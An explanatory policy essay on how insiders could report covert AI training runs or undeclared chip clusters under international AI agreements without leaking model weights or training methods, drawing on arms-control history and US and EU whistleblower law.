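# Reporting that an AI agreement was violated without leaking protected technical secrets

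## What a violation is and why reporting it can expose secrets

In agreements to limit AI development, states or companies promise, for example, to cap the computing power used for any one model or to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Each party wants to know whether the others are keeping their promises, because a state that holds back while a rival secretly continues may end up worse off than if it had never signed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" to mean any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations.

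*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for things like power use. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and intelligence gathering by state agencies. The technical layers will probably stay open to circumvention until engineers solve a long list of research problems, whereas whistleblowing needs no new technology. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

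Arms control gives some reason to take human sources seriously, because in at least two cases the outside world learned of a violation from people before any inspector found it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under a convention that had no inspections, and how it took defectors to expose the programme. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then went in and found Iran in breach of its obligations. These two cases are limited evidence, because violations that nobody ever revealed cannot appear in the record, and the Iranian group went public instead of using a confidential channel.

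### Provers, Verifiers and declarations

Researchers in this field borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover is the state or company that must show it is keeping the agreement, and the Verifier is the state or body that checks. Often each state is both. In nuclear arms control, the Verifier has sometimes been an international organisation, the IAEA, and sometimes the rival itself, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. This difference matters when designing a reporting channel, because a report to an international body might reach a rival, while a rival acting as Verifier receives the report directly.

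The main verification proposals count compute, meaning AI chips and the work those chips do. Building a model takes data, algorithms and compute, and of these only compute is physical and bulky. The chips also come from a narrow supply chain that states could monitor. Electric power is physical too, but it has too many other uses to reveal much. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and suggest that policymakers might go as high as hundreds of thousands, since frontier projects were already nearing that scale in early 2025. Smaller jobs mostly escape detection because they need few people, which leaves few potential witnesses, and because their power use can fall within a sensor's margin of error.

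The process starts with the Prover declaring what AI chips it has and what it used them for. The Verifier then checks that these declarations are accurate and complete. A declaration of ownership describes data centres and the chips in them. A declaration of use is much more detailed, and in Baker and colleagues' scheme it would include the finished model, the code that trained it, and the training data. No Prover would disclose these openly, so the scheme relies on technology that protects confidentiality, such as a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides secure and that outputs only a short verdict.

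### Four ways to break an agreement

Baker and colleagues split the job of verification into four parts, and each part corresponds to a way of cheating.

| Violation | What the Prover does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| False declaration | Reports a use of its chips but misstates what they did | A company reports that a cluster spent the spring answering customers' queries, when it was training a new model |
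| Declared but forbidden use | Reports truthfully something the rules prohibit, and hopes nobody notices | A declared set of training data contains banned biological sequences |
| Undeclared use of known chips | Omits some of the work done on a declared cluster | The declaration lists three training runs and leaves out a fourth |
| Undeclared cluster | Keeps the chips themselves out of the declaration | Chips sit in a hidden part of a known data centre, or at a separate secret site |

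The last two count as undeclared compute. Either could be used for a covert training run, which is the secret training of a model that the agreement forbids or requires the Prover to declare. An undeclared cluster can be spread across several buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, which splits a job across many sites, could let several collections of perhaps 5,000 chips work as one.

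A Prover who means to cheat will pick the route least likely to be detected, so a verification scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part. The Prover can also combine routes, for example by leaving some hours on known chips unreported and running a modest hidden cluster, each too small to cross the threshold alone. Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the overall limit.

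People can report violations that monitoring devices miss. An engineer who has worked at both a declared cluster and a secret one can report on either, while a power meter on the declared cluster records nothing about the secret one. A single whistleblower programme can cover all four kinds of violation.

Such an engineer is also useful for a logical reason. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an uneven burden of proof. A Prover can show fairly easily what a known team is doing, but will struggle to show that no other team exists anywhere. Verifiers get around this partly by counting chips. If declared work accounts for nearly all of a country's chips, few remain for hidden projects, though secretly manufactured chips would make the count wrong. A witness can claim that a particular thing exists in a particular place, which the count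 cannot show. That claim is only a tip until somebody confirms it, but an inspector can go and check it.

### What an insider might give away

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model performs well, which takes thousands of chips several months for a frontier model. Copying the weights is far quicker, and anyone who has a copy can run or modify the model without repeating the training.

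Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models, such as the design of the model, the procedure for adjusting the weights, and the settings that make a large training run succeed. They take even less storage than weights, and an engineer can memorize some of them. With a better method, a developer needs fewer chips to reach the same capability.

Companies guard both because their business depends on them. Frontier development costs billions of dollars, and a competitor who obtains the weights avoids most of that cost. States guard them because they expect AI to matter for economic and military power and don't want adversaries to have them.

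Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs and an engineer discovers one well above the cap. The most convincing evidence is the run's own configuration files, logs and saved copy of the half-trained model. The configuration files set out the method, and the saved copy is a large part of the model. If the engineer sends all this to a Verifier that answers to a rival state, the rival learns of the violation but also receives the technology that the agreement exists to restrain. A leaked algorithm also weakens any limit on chips, because it lets each chip do more. And the engineer may be wrong. If the run turns out to be permitted, the Prover has lost its secrets despite complying with the agreement. A state would seem to have little reason to accept a reporting channel that worked like this.

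How much a report reveals depends on the violation. To report an undeclared cluster, an insider may need to do little more than name a building. Baker and colleagues consider facts about ownership much less sensitive than facts about use, since a competitor gains little from an address. They concede that an adversary could use a list of addresses to pick targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues are more worried. They argue that a military that sees its chips as a crucial part of its strength will not want their locations known, and that even short of war the information would help someone plan a cyberattack. Baker and colleagues' view seems right for commercial data centres, but the objection is a serious one for military sites.

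False declarations and forbidden uses are harder to report safely because the violation is in what the chips computed, and describing that computation can also reveal the weights and methods.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

The general form of this problem is much older than AI. Harack and colleagues call it the transparency-security tradeoff. States need some openness to show compliance, but they restrict openness to protect information that their national security depends on. Inspectors who visit a base to examine nuclear weapons, for example, may also learn about the host's capabilities and vulnerabilities. According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how specific the disclosure is, and how much the other side could learn from its own monitoring.

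Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he was concerned that they would disclose details of his security apparatus, which foreign powers could later use to attack his regime. Such cases are difficult for Verifiers because nuclear inspectors may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding something illegal, when sometimes it is hiding something else, such as details of its security.

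A disclosure is specific if it reveals little beyond what is needed to show compliance. A method that revealed nothing else might involve no tradeoff, but the methods states have considered usually let the Verifier see more than the agreement required. The Biological Weapons Convention still lacks a formal verification protocol largely for this reason. Offensive and defensive research look much alike, so an effective Verifier would have to collect information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary information. The convention is probably the closest precedent for AI, where private firms also hold many of the secrets and the same equipment can be used for permitted and prohibited work.

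An inspection can expose new secrets unless a rival's intelligence agencies already know everything it might accidentally reveal, which is unlikely for AI. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it draws, but not what it is computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside cannot reliably verify rules on AI by itself.

The designer of a reporting channel can control how specific reports are, but not how sensitive model weights are or what foreign spies already know. A report that a certain address holds about 8,000 undeclared AI chips gives the Verifier plenty to check and tells a competitor almost nothing useful. Harack and colleagues think workable tradeoffs are likely for most of the agreements they study, largely because engineers can fix in advance what purpose-built hardware outputs. It is harder to limit what a frightened employee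 with a folder of documents reveals.

A channel for reporting a violation while revealing as little else as possible needs four parts. An intermediary authorized to see protected information receives the tip and passes on only what the recipient needs. A report form limits what the insider discloses. A submission system lets the insider get the report out of a workplace where staff may be monitored. A follow-up inspection, sometimes a challenge inspection at short notice, determines whether the tip is true, so the insider doesn't have to prove it with documents.

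### AI agreements in December 2026

No binding international agreement that limits AI development and provides for verification appears to be in force as of early December 2026. States do sign AI treaties. In July, for example, twenty-nine countries founded an intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), but founding an organisation is different from accepting limits that others may check. In September, ministers were still calling for negotiations to begin on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*). Verification between the US and China, the two leading AI powers, remains a research topic. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores the possibilities and limits of such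 cooperation.

This could change quickly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a shock that pushed rivals to cooperate. If they are right, negotiators may have little time to design a reporting channel from scratch.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary US agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed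 The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

The Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November, and Britain hopes to secure agreement on it during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The list makes developers responsible for reporting, but a developer that is hiding a violation will not report itself, so an insider would have to report it.

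How that insider can report a violation depends largely on the agreement's legal form. Under domestic law, the Verifier is usually a regulator in the same country, so a report need not cross a border, and whistleblower statutes can specify who may tell what to whom. Breaking a voluntary accord is not in itself illegal, so a tip would naturally go to the company's own safety staff, auditors or board, and an insider who went further would have only the protection that other laws happened to give.

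Treaties are the hardest case. The Prover may be the state itself, the Verifier may be foreign, and the evidence may be a state secret as well as a trade secret. The government that would normally protect a whistleblower could be the one breaking the agreement. Even when a company commits the violation, the Verifier has to work out whether the company's government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at whether that government reported it. Governments are well placed to notice violations on their own territory, so a report points to the company as the culprit, while silence raises the suspicion that the government was complicit.

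## Deciding what a report must say and what it must leave out

A Verifier needs only a little of what an insider may know about a covert training run to open an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover and the Verifier agree in advance on what a protected report may contain. Employees could describe a suspected violation at a high level and give leads for investigating it, but could send the Prover's models, data or code only to a system that keeps them confidential. The two sides would also agree on which questions the Verifier may ask, so that employees could tell the Prover if the Verifier was pressing them for trade secrets.

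That is a sensible start, but a ban on sending files doesn't stop an engineer from describing a training method from memory. "High-level" needs a more exact definition, which is easiest to find by working through a particular violation.

### A covert run on 20,000 chips

Suppose a Prover secretly trains a model on 20,000 AI chips for 90 days. The chips might be in a hidden building, or in a declared data centre whose declaration leaves the run out. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. No training run gets full speed out of its chips, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the theoretical maximum that a run achieves is its utilisation, which here is 40%. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

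20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The run also takes 43.2 million chip-hours (20,000 chips times 2,160 hours), a figure that stays the same whatever the utilisation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and make states report any run above 10²² before it starts. The draft comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The example run passes the reporting threshold in about 21 minutes and the ban threshold in about 35 hours, and it finishes at 62 times the limit.

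The run is so far over the limit that the Verifier needs very little precision. Over 90 days, 20,000 chips would break the ban at less than 1% utilisation, and about 320 chips would break it at 40%. An insider who reports that several thousand chips have been training a model since the spring has described a violation, even without exact figures. The insider also doesn't need to know whether the Prover is building a new model or improving an old one, because the run passes the draft's limit for further training of existing models, 10²³ operations, in three and a half hours.

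A violation is harder to report safely when the run exceeds the limit by only a small margin. If a treaty allowed 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the same chips would stay within the limit at 30% utilisation and break it at 40%, so the insider would have to disclose the utilisation to show that anything was wrong. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below what developers used for near-frontier models in August 2025. They did so out of caution about dangerous capabilities, but a low limit also reduces how much an insider must disclose to show a violation.

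If the chips are in a hidden building, the insider can leave training out of the report. Article V of the draft requires states to keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility, so twenty thousand undeclared chips break the rule even if nobody has switched them on.

### Three groups of facts

The facts an insider might know about this run fall into three groups. Opening facts are enough to start an inquiry. Supporting details would help the Verifier, but a rival could also learn something from them. Protected content is the technology itself, which the Verifier does not need at this stage.

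| Fact | In the example | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening facts** | | |
| Site | A named building | Where to aim spies or, in a war, missiles |
| Dates | Roughly March to May | When a new model might be ready |
| Rough number of chips | 10,000 to 30,000 | That the project is large |
| False declaration | The building is missing from the list of clusters | Almost nothing beyond the violation |
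| **Supporting details** | | |
| Exact number and type of chips | 20,000 of a particular model | Which chips the Prover can obtain, and how many |
| Utilisation | 40% | How good the Prover's engineers are at running large clusters |
| Total operations | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | How large a run the Prover thinks worth paying for |
| Names of projects and teams | A code name | What to search for in stolen emails, and whom to recruit |
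| **Protected content** | | |
| Code and training recipe | Model design, settings, order of training stages | How to repeat the run, perhaps with fewer chips |
| Training data | The collection itself or a list of what is in it | What to collect or imitate |
| Weights | A saved copy of the model | The model |

The site is the most sensitive of the opening facts, but an inquiry can hardly begin without it. A report could in principle consist of only a yes or no, but the Verifier would then need other sources to work out where to look.

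A possible test for an opening fact is whether the treaty already requires the state to disclose it. The MIRI draft requires each state to give the treaty's technical body a register of its clusters, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and to update it at least every 90 days. A Prover that has promised to disclose the address of every cluster has little ground to object when an insider discloses one it left out. The type and exact number of chips would also be opening facts under the MIRI draft, but they would remain supporting details under a treaty without such a register, so negotiators would have to draw up the list of opening facts for each agreement.

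Utilisation is less sensitive than it looks. Baker and colleagues note that developers already commonly reach about 50% in training, and that the room for improvement is limited. A rival would therefore gain little from learning that this run reached 40%, unless it also learned how the Prover's engineers connected the chips or divided up the work. Disclosing a project's name may do more damage. If only thirty people know a code name, using it in a report narrows the search for the insider.

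The MIRI draft relies on supervised access for protected content. Before a state could start a permitted run above 10²² operations, it would have to show the technical body all the training code and data. Staff would examine them under supervision, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. However, the state would have to supply copies of the model itself on request. A state might accept those terms and still refuse to let an employee who only suspects a violation send the same files abroad.

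### How harmless details combine

The insider also has to check the facts in combination, because a rival can calculate a missing fact from the others. Suppose the insider leaves out the utilisation but gives the type and number of chips, the dates and the total operations. At full speed, 20,000 of these chips would perform about 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Dividing the reported total of 6.2 × 10²⁵ by that gives 40%, the utilisation the insider meant to withhold.

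The missing information can also come from another insider. Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. If someone on the data team separately reports that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a rival with both reports can estimate that it has about 690 billion weights, even though neither insider disclosed its size.

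Rounding makes such calculations less useful. If the report gives the number of chips only as 10,000 to 30,000, the same division puts the utilisation anywhere between 27% and 80%. Leaving out the total operations prevents the calculation, and the Verifier can still make its own rough estimate from the opening facts. Even so, someone has to compare each new report with earlier ones and with what is already public before passing it on. An insider working alone can't do this because they don't know what others have reported.

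Reporting public information can also be risky for an insider. Igor Sutyagin, a Russian arms-control researcher, was tried over papers he had supplied to foreigners. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the defence had solid evidence that everything in them had already been published, and Sutyagin had never had access to state secrets. The jury still convicted him, after the judge worded its questions in a way that favoured the prosecution. The verdict reflects the Russian courts more than any sound theory of secrecy, but some of the states that might sign an AI treaty have similar courts.

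### Who knows about which violation

How much an insider could give away depends partly on their job. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would know about each type of violation. The right-hand column below shows which of them could report it without knowing any algorithmic secrets.

| Violation | Who would know | Who could report it without knowing the training method |
|---|---|---|
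| False declaration, or declared but forbidden use | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; officials and managers who ordered or coordinated the violation; engineers who deceive the monitoring devices | Some officials and managers |
| Undeclared use of known chips | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, or on permitted work altered to hide it; officials and managers; engineers who deceive the monitoring devices; staff who run or oversee the cluster | Some officials and managers; many of the cluster's staff |
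| Undeclared cluster | All of these kinds of staff, plus builders, maintenance workers and guards; suppliers of chips, power and equipment; people who design and install the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff | Almost everyone outside the research team |

A hidden cluster needs an electrician who knows where the building is and how much power it can draw, a supplier who knows how many chips arrived and when, and an accountant who knows what it all cost. Together they know most of the facts a report would start with. They never learned the training recipe, so they could not reveal it even under interrogation. A Prover worried about its secrets therefore takes the least risk by letting a Verifier talk to them.

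A builder often won't know that the site is undeclared, since states are unlikely to publish their declarations. Baker and colleagues therefore propose interviews that don't depend on the employee knowing of a violation. The Verifier could ask for facts that should match the declarations, or invite the employee to check the declarations about his or her own work. In the simple method they sketch for the second option, the Prover loads the declarations onto a computer, and the employee reads them while a representative of each side watches the room from where neither can see the screen. The Verifier learns only whether the declarations about that work are true.

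If a Prover misstates what a declared cluster computed, the builders and accountants will see nothing wrong. The people who know will mostly be researchers, so they most need a form with fields for the site, the dates and the false statement, and no field for explaining how the model works.

### When the violation is itself a secret

An insider can leave out every technical method and still break the law, because a state may classify the violation itself. A government that hides a computing cluster will presumably classify its address too. Russia did something similar with chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, written in late 1993 and posted online in 2016, describes the case of Vladimir Petrenko, a former army officer who fell ill after volunteering to test a protective suit in 1982. He came to believe that the army had exposed him to a new chemical agent,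 and said so publicly. The authorities accused him of betraying a state secret, which was only the fact that the Soviet army had carried out chemical warfare experiments. They also accused him of making up his story, which contradicted the charge that he had revealed a secret.

The case of Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a secret Moscow institute that developed nerve agents, is better documented. He first wrote about the institute's work in *Kuranty*, a Moscow newspaper, in September 1991, according to CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019). The West did not react, and the institute dismissed him the following February, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero* (1992). In September 1992 he and a colleague, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that the institute had created a nerve agent more effective than VX, until then the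 deadliest known. Russia had reportedly produced it in industrial quantities and finished testing it in Uzbekistan early that year, while assuring other countries that it had stopped making such weapons.

Clarke (1994) noted in *Secret trial of Russian scientist* that the article did not name the substance or give its formula. The name, Novichok, appeared later in the *Baltimore Sun*. Its reporter Will Englund recalled in the *NZ Herald* that he had tracked down more scientists from the institute before publishing the name. Mirzayanov and Fyodorov had kept almost entirely to what would count as opening facts: a place, a period, a rough quantity and a broken promise. The main exception was that they named the general they held responsible, and Mirzayanov's wife believed that this provoked the authorities.

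Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. Chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets at the time, according to an article by David Wise that a US senator placed in the Congressional Record (Moynihan, 1994, *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*). The prime minister added them on 30 March 1993 in a top-secret order. When the closed trial began in January 1994, Mirzayanov argued that he had disclosed no technical information about making the weapon, but the judges rejected all his motions, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial 'a Crime'*, 1994). He refused to attend and went back to prison for almost four weeks. On 11 March, the acting prosecutor general closed the case on the ground that Mirzayanov had committed no crime, according to the Iofe Center's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*.

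Leaving out the formula probably helped Mirzayanov, since it gave the prosecutors a respectable reason to stop. But Wise credited Western pressure for much of the outcome, and Englund remembered a government looking for an excuse to drop the case. By then Mirzayanov had lost his job and gone to prison twice. A court later awarded him compensation, but a higher court overturned the award, as The Moscow Times reported in *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*. Reporting only the fact of a violation is a weak defence when the law makes that fact a secret, so an agreement would have to protect such reports explicitly.

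Leaving out the method also made the story harder to believe, and the Western experts whom Englund consulted in September 1992 were sceptical. A report that contains only enough facts to open an inquiry depends on someone having the power to conduct one. Under a working treaty, an inspector could have settled the matter by visiting the institute. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons, did not open for signature until January 1993 and was not yet in force when the case ended. Russian officials could argue that the work broke no formal commitment. Higgins (1994), in *Whistle-blower emerges from jail in Moscow*, agreed that it violated no international agreement, though it contradicted pledges by two presidents.

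Mirzayanov eventually published the formulas in his 2008 book. He had supported the convention because he hoped it would list Novichok among its prohibited chemicals. After waiting 14 years in vain, he wrote, he felt he had no choice but to publish (Mirzayanov, 2009). Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the convention, were discussing the agents by 2011, according to *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use*. Changes to the list took effect only in 2020, after someone used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

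The method did matter in the end, because a list of banned chemicals has to identify them. But only the officials who maintained the list needed the formulas, and Mirzayanov gave the formulas to everyone who bought his book. His colleague Vladimir Uglev had warned years earlier that anyone who knew the formulas could easily make these agents from commercially available chemicals. Yet in early 1994 Uglev threatened to reveal the formula at a press conference if the authorities did not respond to his complaints about unsafe disposal of chemical weapons. An engineer whose tip about a covert training run goes unanswered might be similarly tempted to publish the model's weights, and could not take them back once others had copied them.

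## Setting out in law what may be reported and to whom

Suppose an engineer at a US company knows about the covert run on 20,000 chips and wants to report it without breaking the law. Whether the engineer can do so depends on which disclosures the law protects, who may receive them, how sure the engineer has to be, and whether a nondisclosure agreement can override the protection. Legislators in California, New York and Washington have enacted or proposed rules on these questions, but no AI treaty existed when they wrote them, and the rules fit a treaty violation poorly in places.

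### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and training methods qualify, and the address of a hidden data centre might. Under US law, a company can sue an employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has provided an exception to trade secret liability, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, the employee must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

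This immunity covers a wide range of material. The engineer could give a federal prosecutor the half-trained model itself and still be immune, as long as the disclosure was confidential and made only to report a suspected violation of law. But the act does not excuse someone who broke into a computer system to get the files. It gives immunity only from trade secret law, so an employer might still sue for breach of contract. It also does not cover disclosures to officials of a foreign government or a treaty body.

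The suspected wrong must also be a violation of law, and a breach of an international agreement may not be one. Ratified treaties are part of US law, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some have no force in US courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. An AI treaty would probably need such a law, because it would bind governments while companies do most of the training. Until Congress acted, a company that trained a model above the treaty's limit might not be breaking any US law.

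The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive makes the disclosure of a trade secret lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions. One condition is that the person reporting had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer who attached model weights to a report about a hidden building would struggle to show that. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use them or pass them on only as far as needed to follow up the report. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

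US law controls leaks mainly by restricting who may receive a secret, while the EU directive also requires a reason for including it. The EU test is the better model for a channel meant to disclose as little as possible, although a frightened employee may find it hard to judge what is necessary. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, which would not automatically include breaches of an AI treaty, and it does not change the rules on classified information. Scher and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act extends the directive's protections to people who report breaches of that act. Legislators could do the same for an EU law that implemented an AI treaty.

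### AI whistleblower laws in December 2026

Immunity under trade secret law does not stop an employer from firing an engineer who reports a violation. Protection against retaliation comes from other statutes, most of them state laws.

| Law | What an employee may report | Who may receive it | Would a breach of an AI treaty count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A violation of federal, state or local law | Government agencies; people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem | Only if a law implements the treaty |
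| California's SB 53 | A breach of SB 53 itself, or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general; federal authorities; people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem | Rarely |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors; US public bodies | Only if a law implements the treaty or the breach is itself dangerous |
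| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Lawbreaking, a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a weakness that could let outsiders steal models | Appropriate government officials; people in the company | Possibly, as a danger to national security |

LawAI considers section 1102.5 the most important existing protection because most frontier developers are headquartered in California. The section still lets employers enforce trade secret confidentiality, so an engineer who relies on it is safer reporting a site, dates and a rough number of chips than reporting how the model works.

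The whistleblower protections in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, cover fewer people than its sponsors first proposed. LawAI had praised an early version for including contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out electricians, chip suppliers, accountants and many researchers.

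SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the law protects a safety warning only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example run is smaller than that, so SB 53 would not cover a company that had never trained anything larger.

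New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower clause, so employees depend on section 740 of the state's labour law. That section is broader than SB 53 because it covers workers in every industry, including independent contractors, and the danger they report need not be catastrophic. But it defines "law" as statutes, executive orders, regulations and official rulings, and does not mention treaties. Employees must also normally try to tell their employer before they go to a public body. They are exempt if they reasonably believe that the employer would destroy evidence, and anyone reporting a covert training run would probably need this exemption.

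The proposed federal act would help most with a treaty. Bullock and Arnold (2025) stress in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the act would protect warnings about serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. An engineer could argue that secretly breaking an agreement with China endangers national security, since China might respond by abandoning its own limits. The employer could reply that the act covers only dangers posed by AI, and that this model is harmless. Nobody can say how a court would decide, which is a good reason for a treaty's implementing law to mention treaty breaches explicitly.

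Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing for export controls in the defence bill at the start of December. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and any bill that has not passed by then lapses.

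### How sure the insider must be

Insiders are sometimes wrong, and a law that protected only accurate reports would deter nearly everyone from reporting. Most of these statutes therefore base protection on whether the employee had reasonable grounds. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a partner think tank, defines a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. An engineer who overestimated the number of chips by half would still be protected if the estimate was reasonable given what he or she could see.

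Ganz and Koch would also protect people whatever their motive, because employers often defeat valid claims by arguing that the employee had mixed motives. The MIRI draft covers people who provide credible information "in good faith". A Prover could use that phrase to shift an inquiry from the chips to whether the engineer had a grudge.

Under a treaty, an insider such as an electrician may not know whether a site has been declared, a difficulty that seldom arises under domestic statutes. A law that protects only people who suspect a violation would not protect the electrician for truthfully answering an inspector's questions. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting anyone who assists a lawful investigation, which would help once an inquiry is open. An implementing law could go further and protect any truthful statement of the opening facts to an authorized recipient, even if the speaker suspects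 nothing.

### Nondisclosure agreements

In 2024, news broke that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign lifelong nondisparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI apologized and promised to drop the terms. LawAI notes that the law that allowed them has not changed, so other companies can still ask for something similar. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but not knowing in advance what a court will do is enough to keep employees quiet.

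Legislators can punish companies that use confidentiality agreements to block reports, or they can make those agreements unenforceable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17 takes the first approach, forbidding anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person reporting securities violations to the SEC. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written by a law firm for employers, observes that the SEC now gives less priority to enforcing this rule. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act takes the second approach. Under it, no contract or condition of employment could waive an employee's rights under the Act. That seems more dependable, since the employee can rely on the clause in court whatever the regulator's priorities are. The final text of SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent protected reports. LawAI had warned that an earlier version, which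 mentioned only rules, regulations and policies, might miss agreements with individual employees.

None of these clauses cancels a whole nondisclosure agreement. A company can still enforce it against an engineer who sends model weights to a competitor, because that is not a protected disclosure.

### The objection that protection licenses leaks

Companies worry that legislators will define protected disclosures too broadly. According to LawAI, if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one employee with access to them. Such a law might also protect someone who published details of a model's dangerous abilities, which would help criminals or hostile states reproduce them.

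LawAI replies that legislators could protect only reports to a designated office or hotline, preferably one experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security. Bullock and Arnold consider the federal bill narrow enough already, because it does not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups and probably does not protect reports of highly speculative dangers. AIWI's guide would protect reports to more recipients, including regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, but would require the authorities to keep both the information and the whistleblower's identity confidential. It does not recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States because, Ganz and Koch say, US law has no precedent for it. They acknowledge that international best practice protects going public when the danger is grave or the authorities persistently ignore it.

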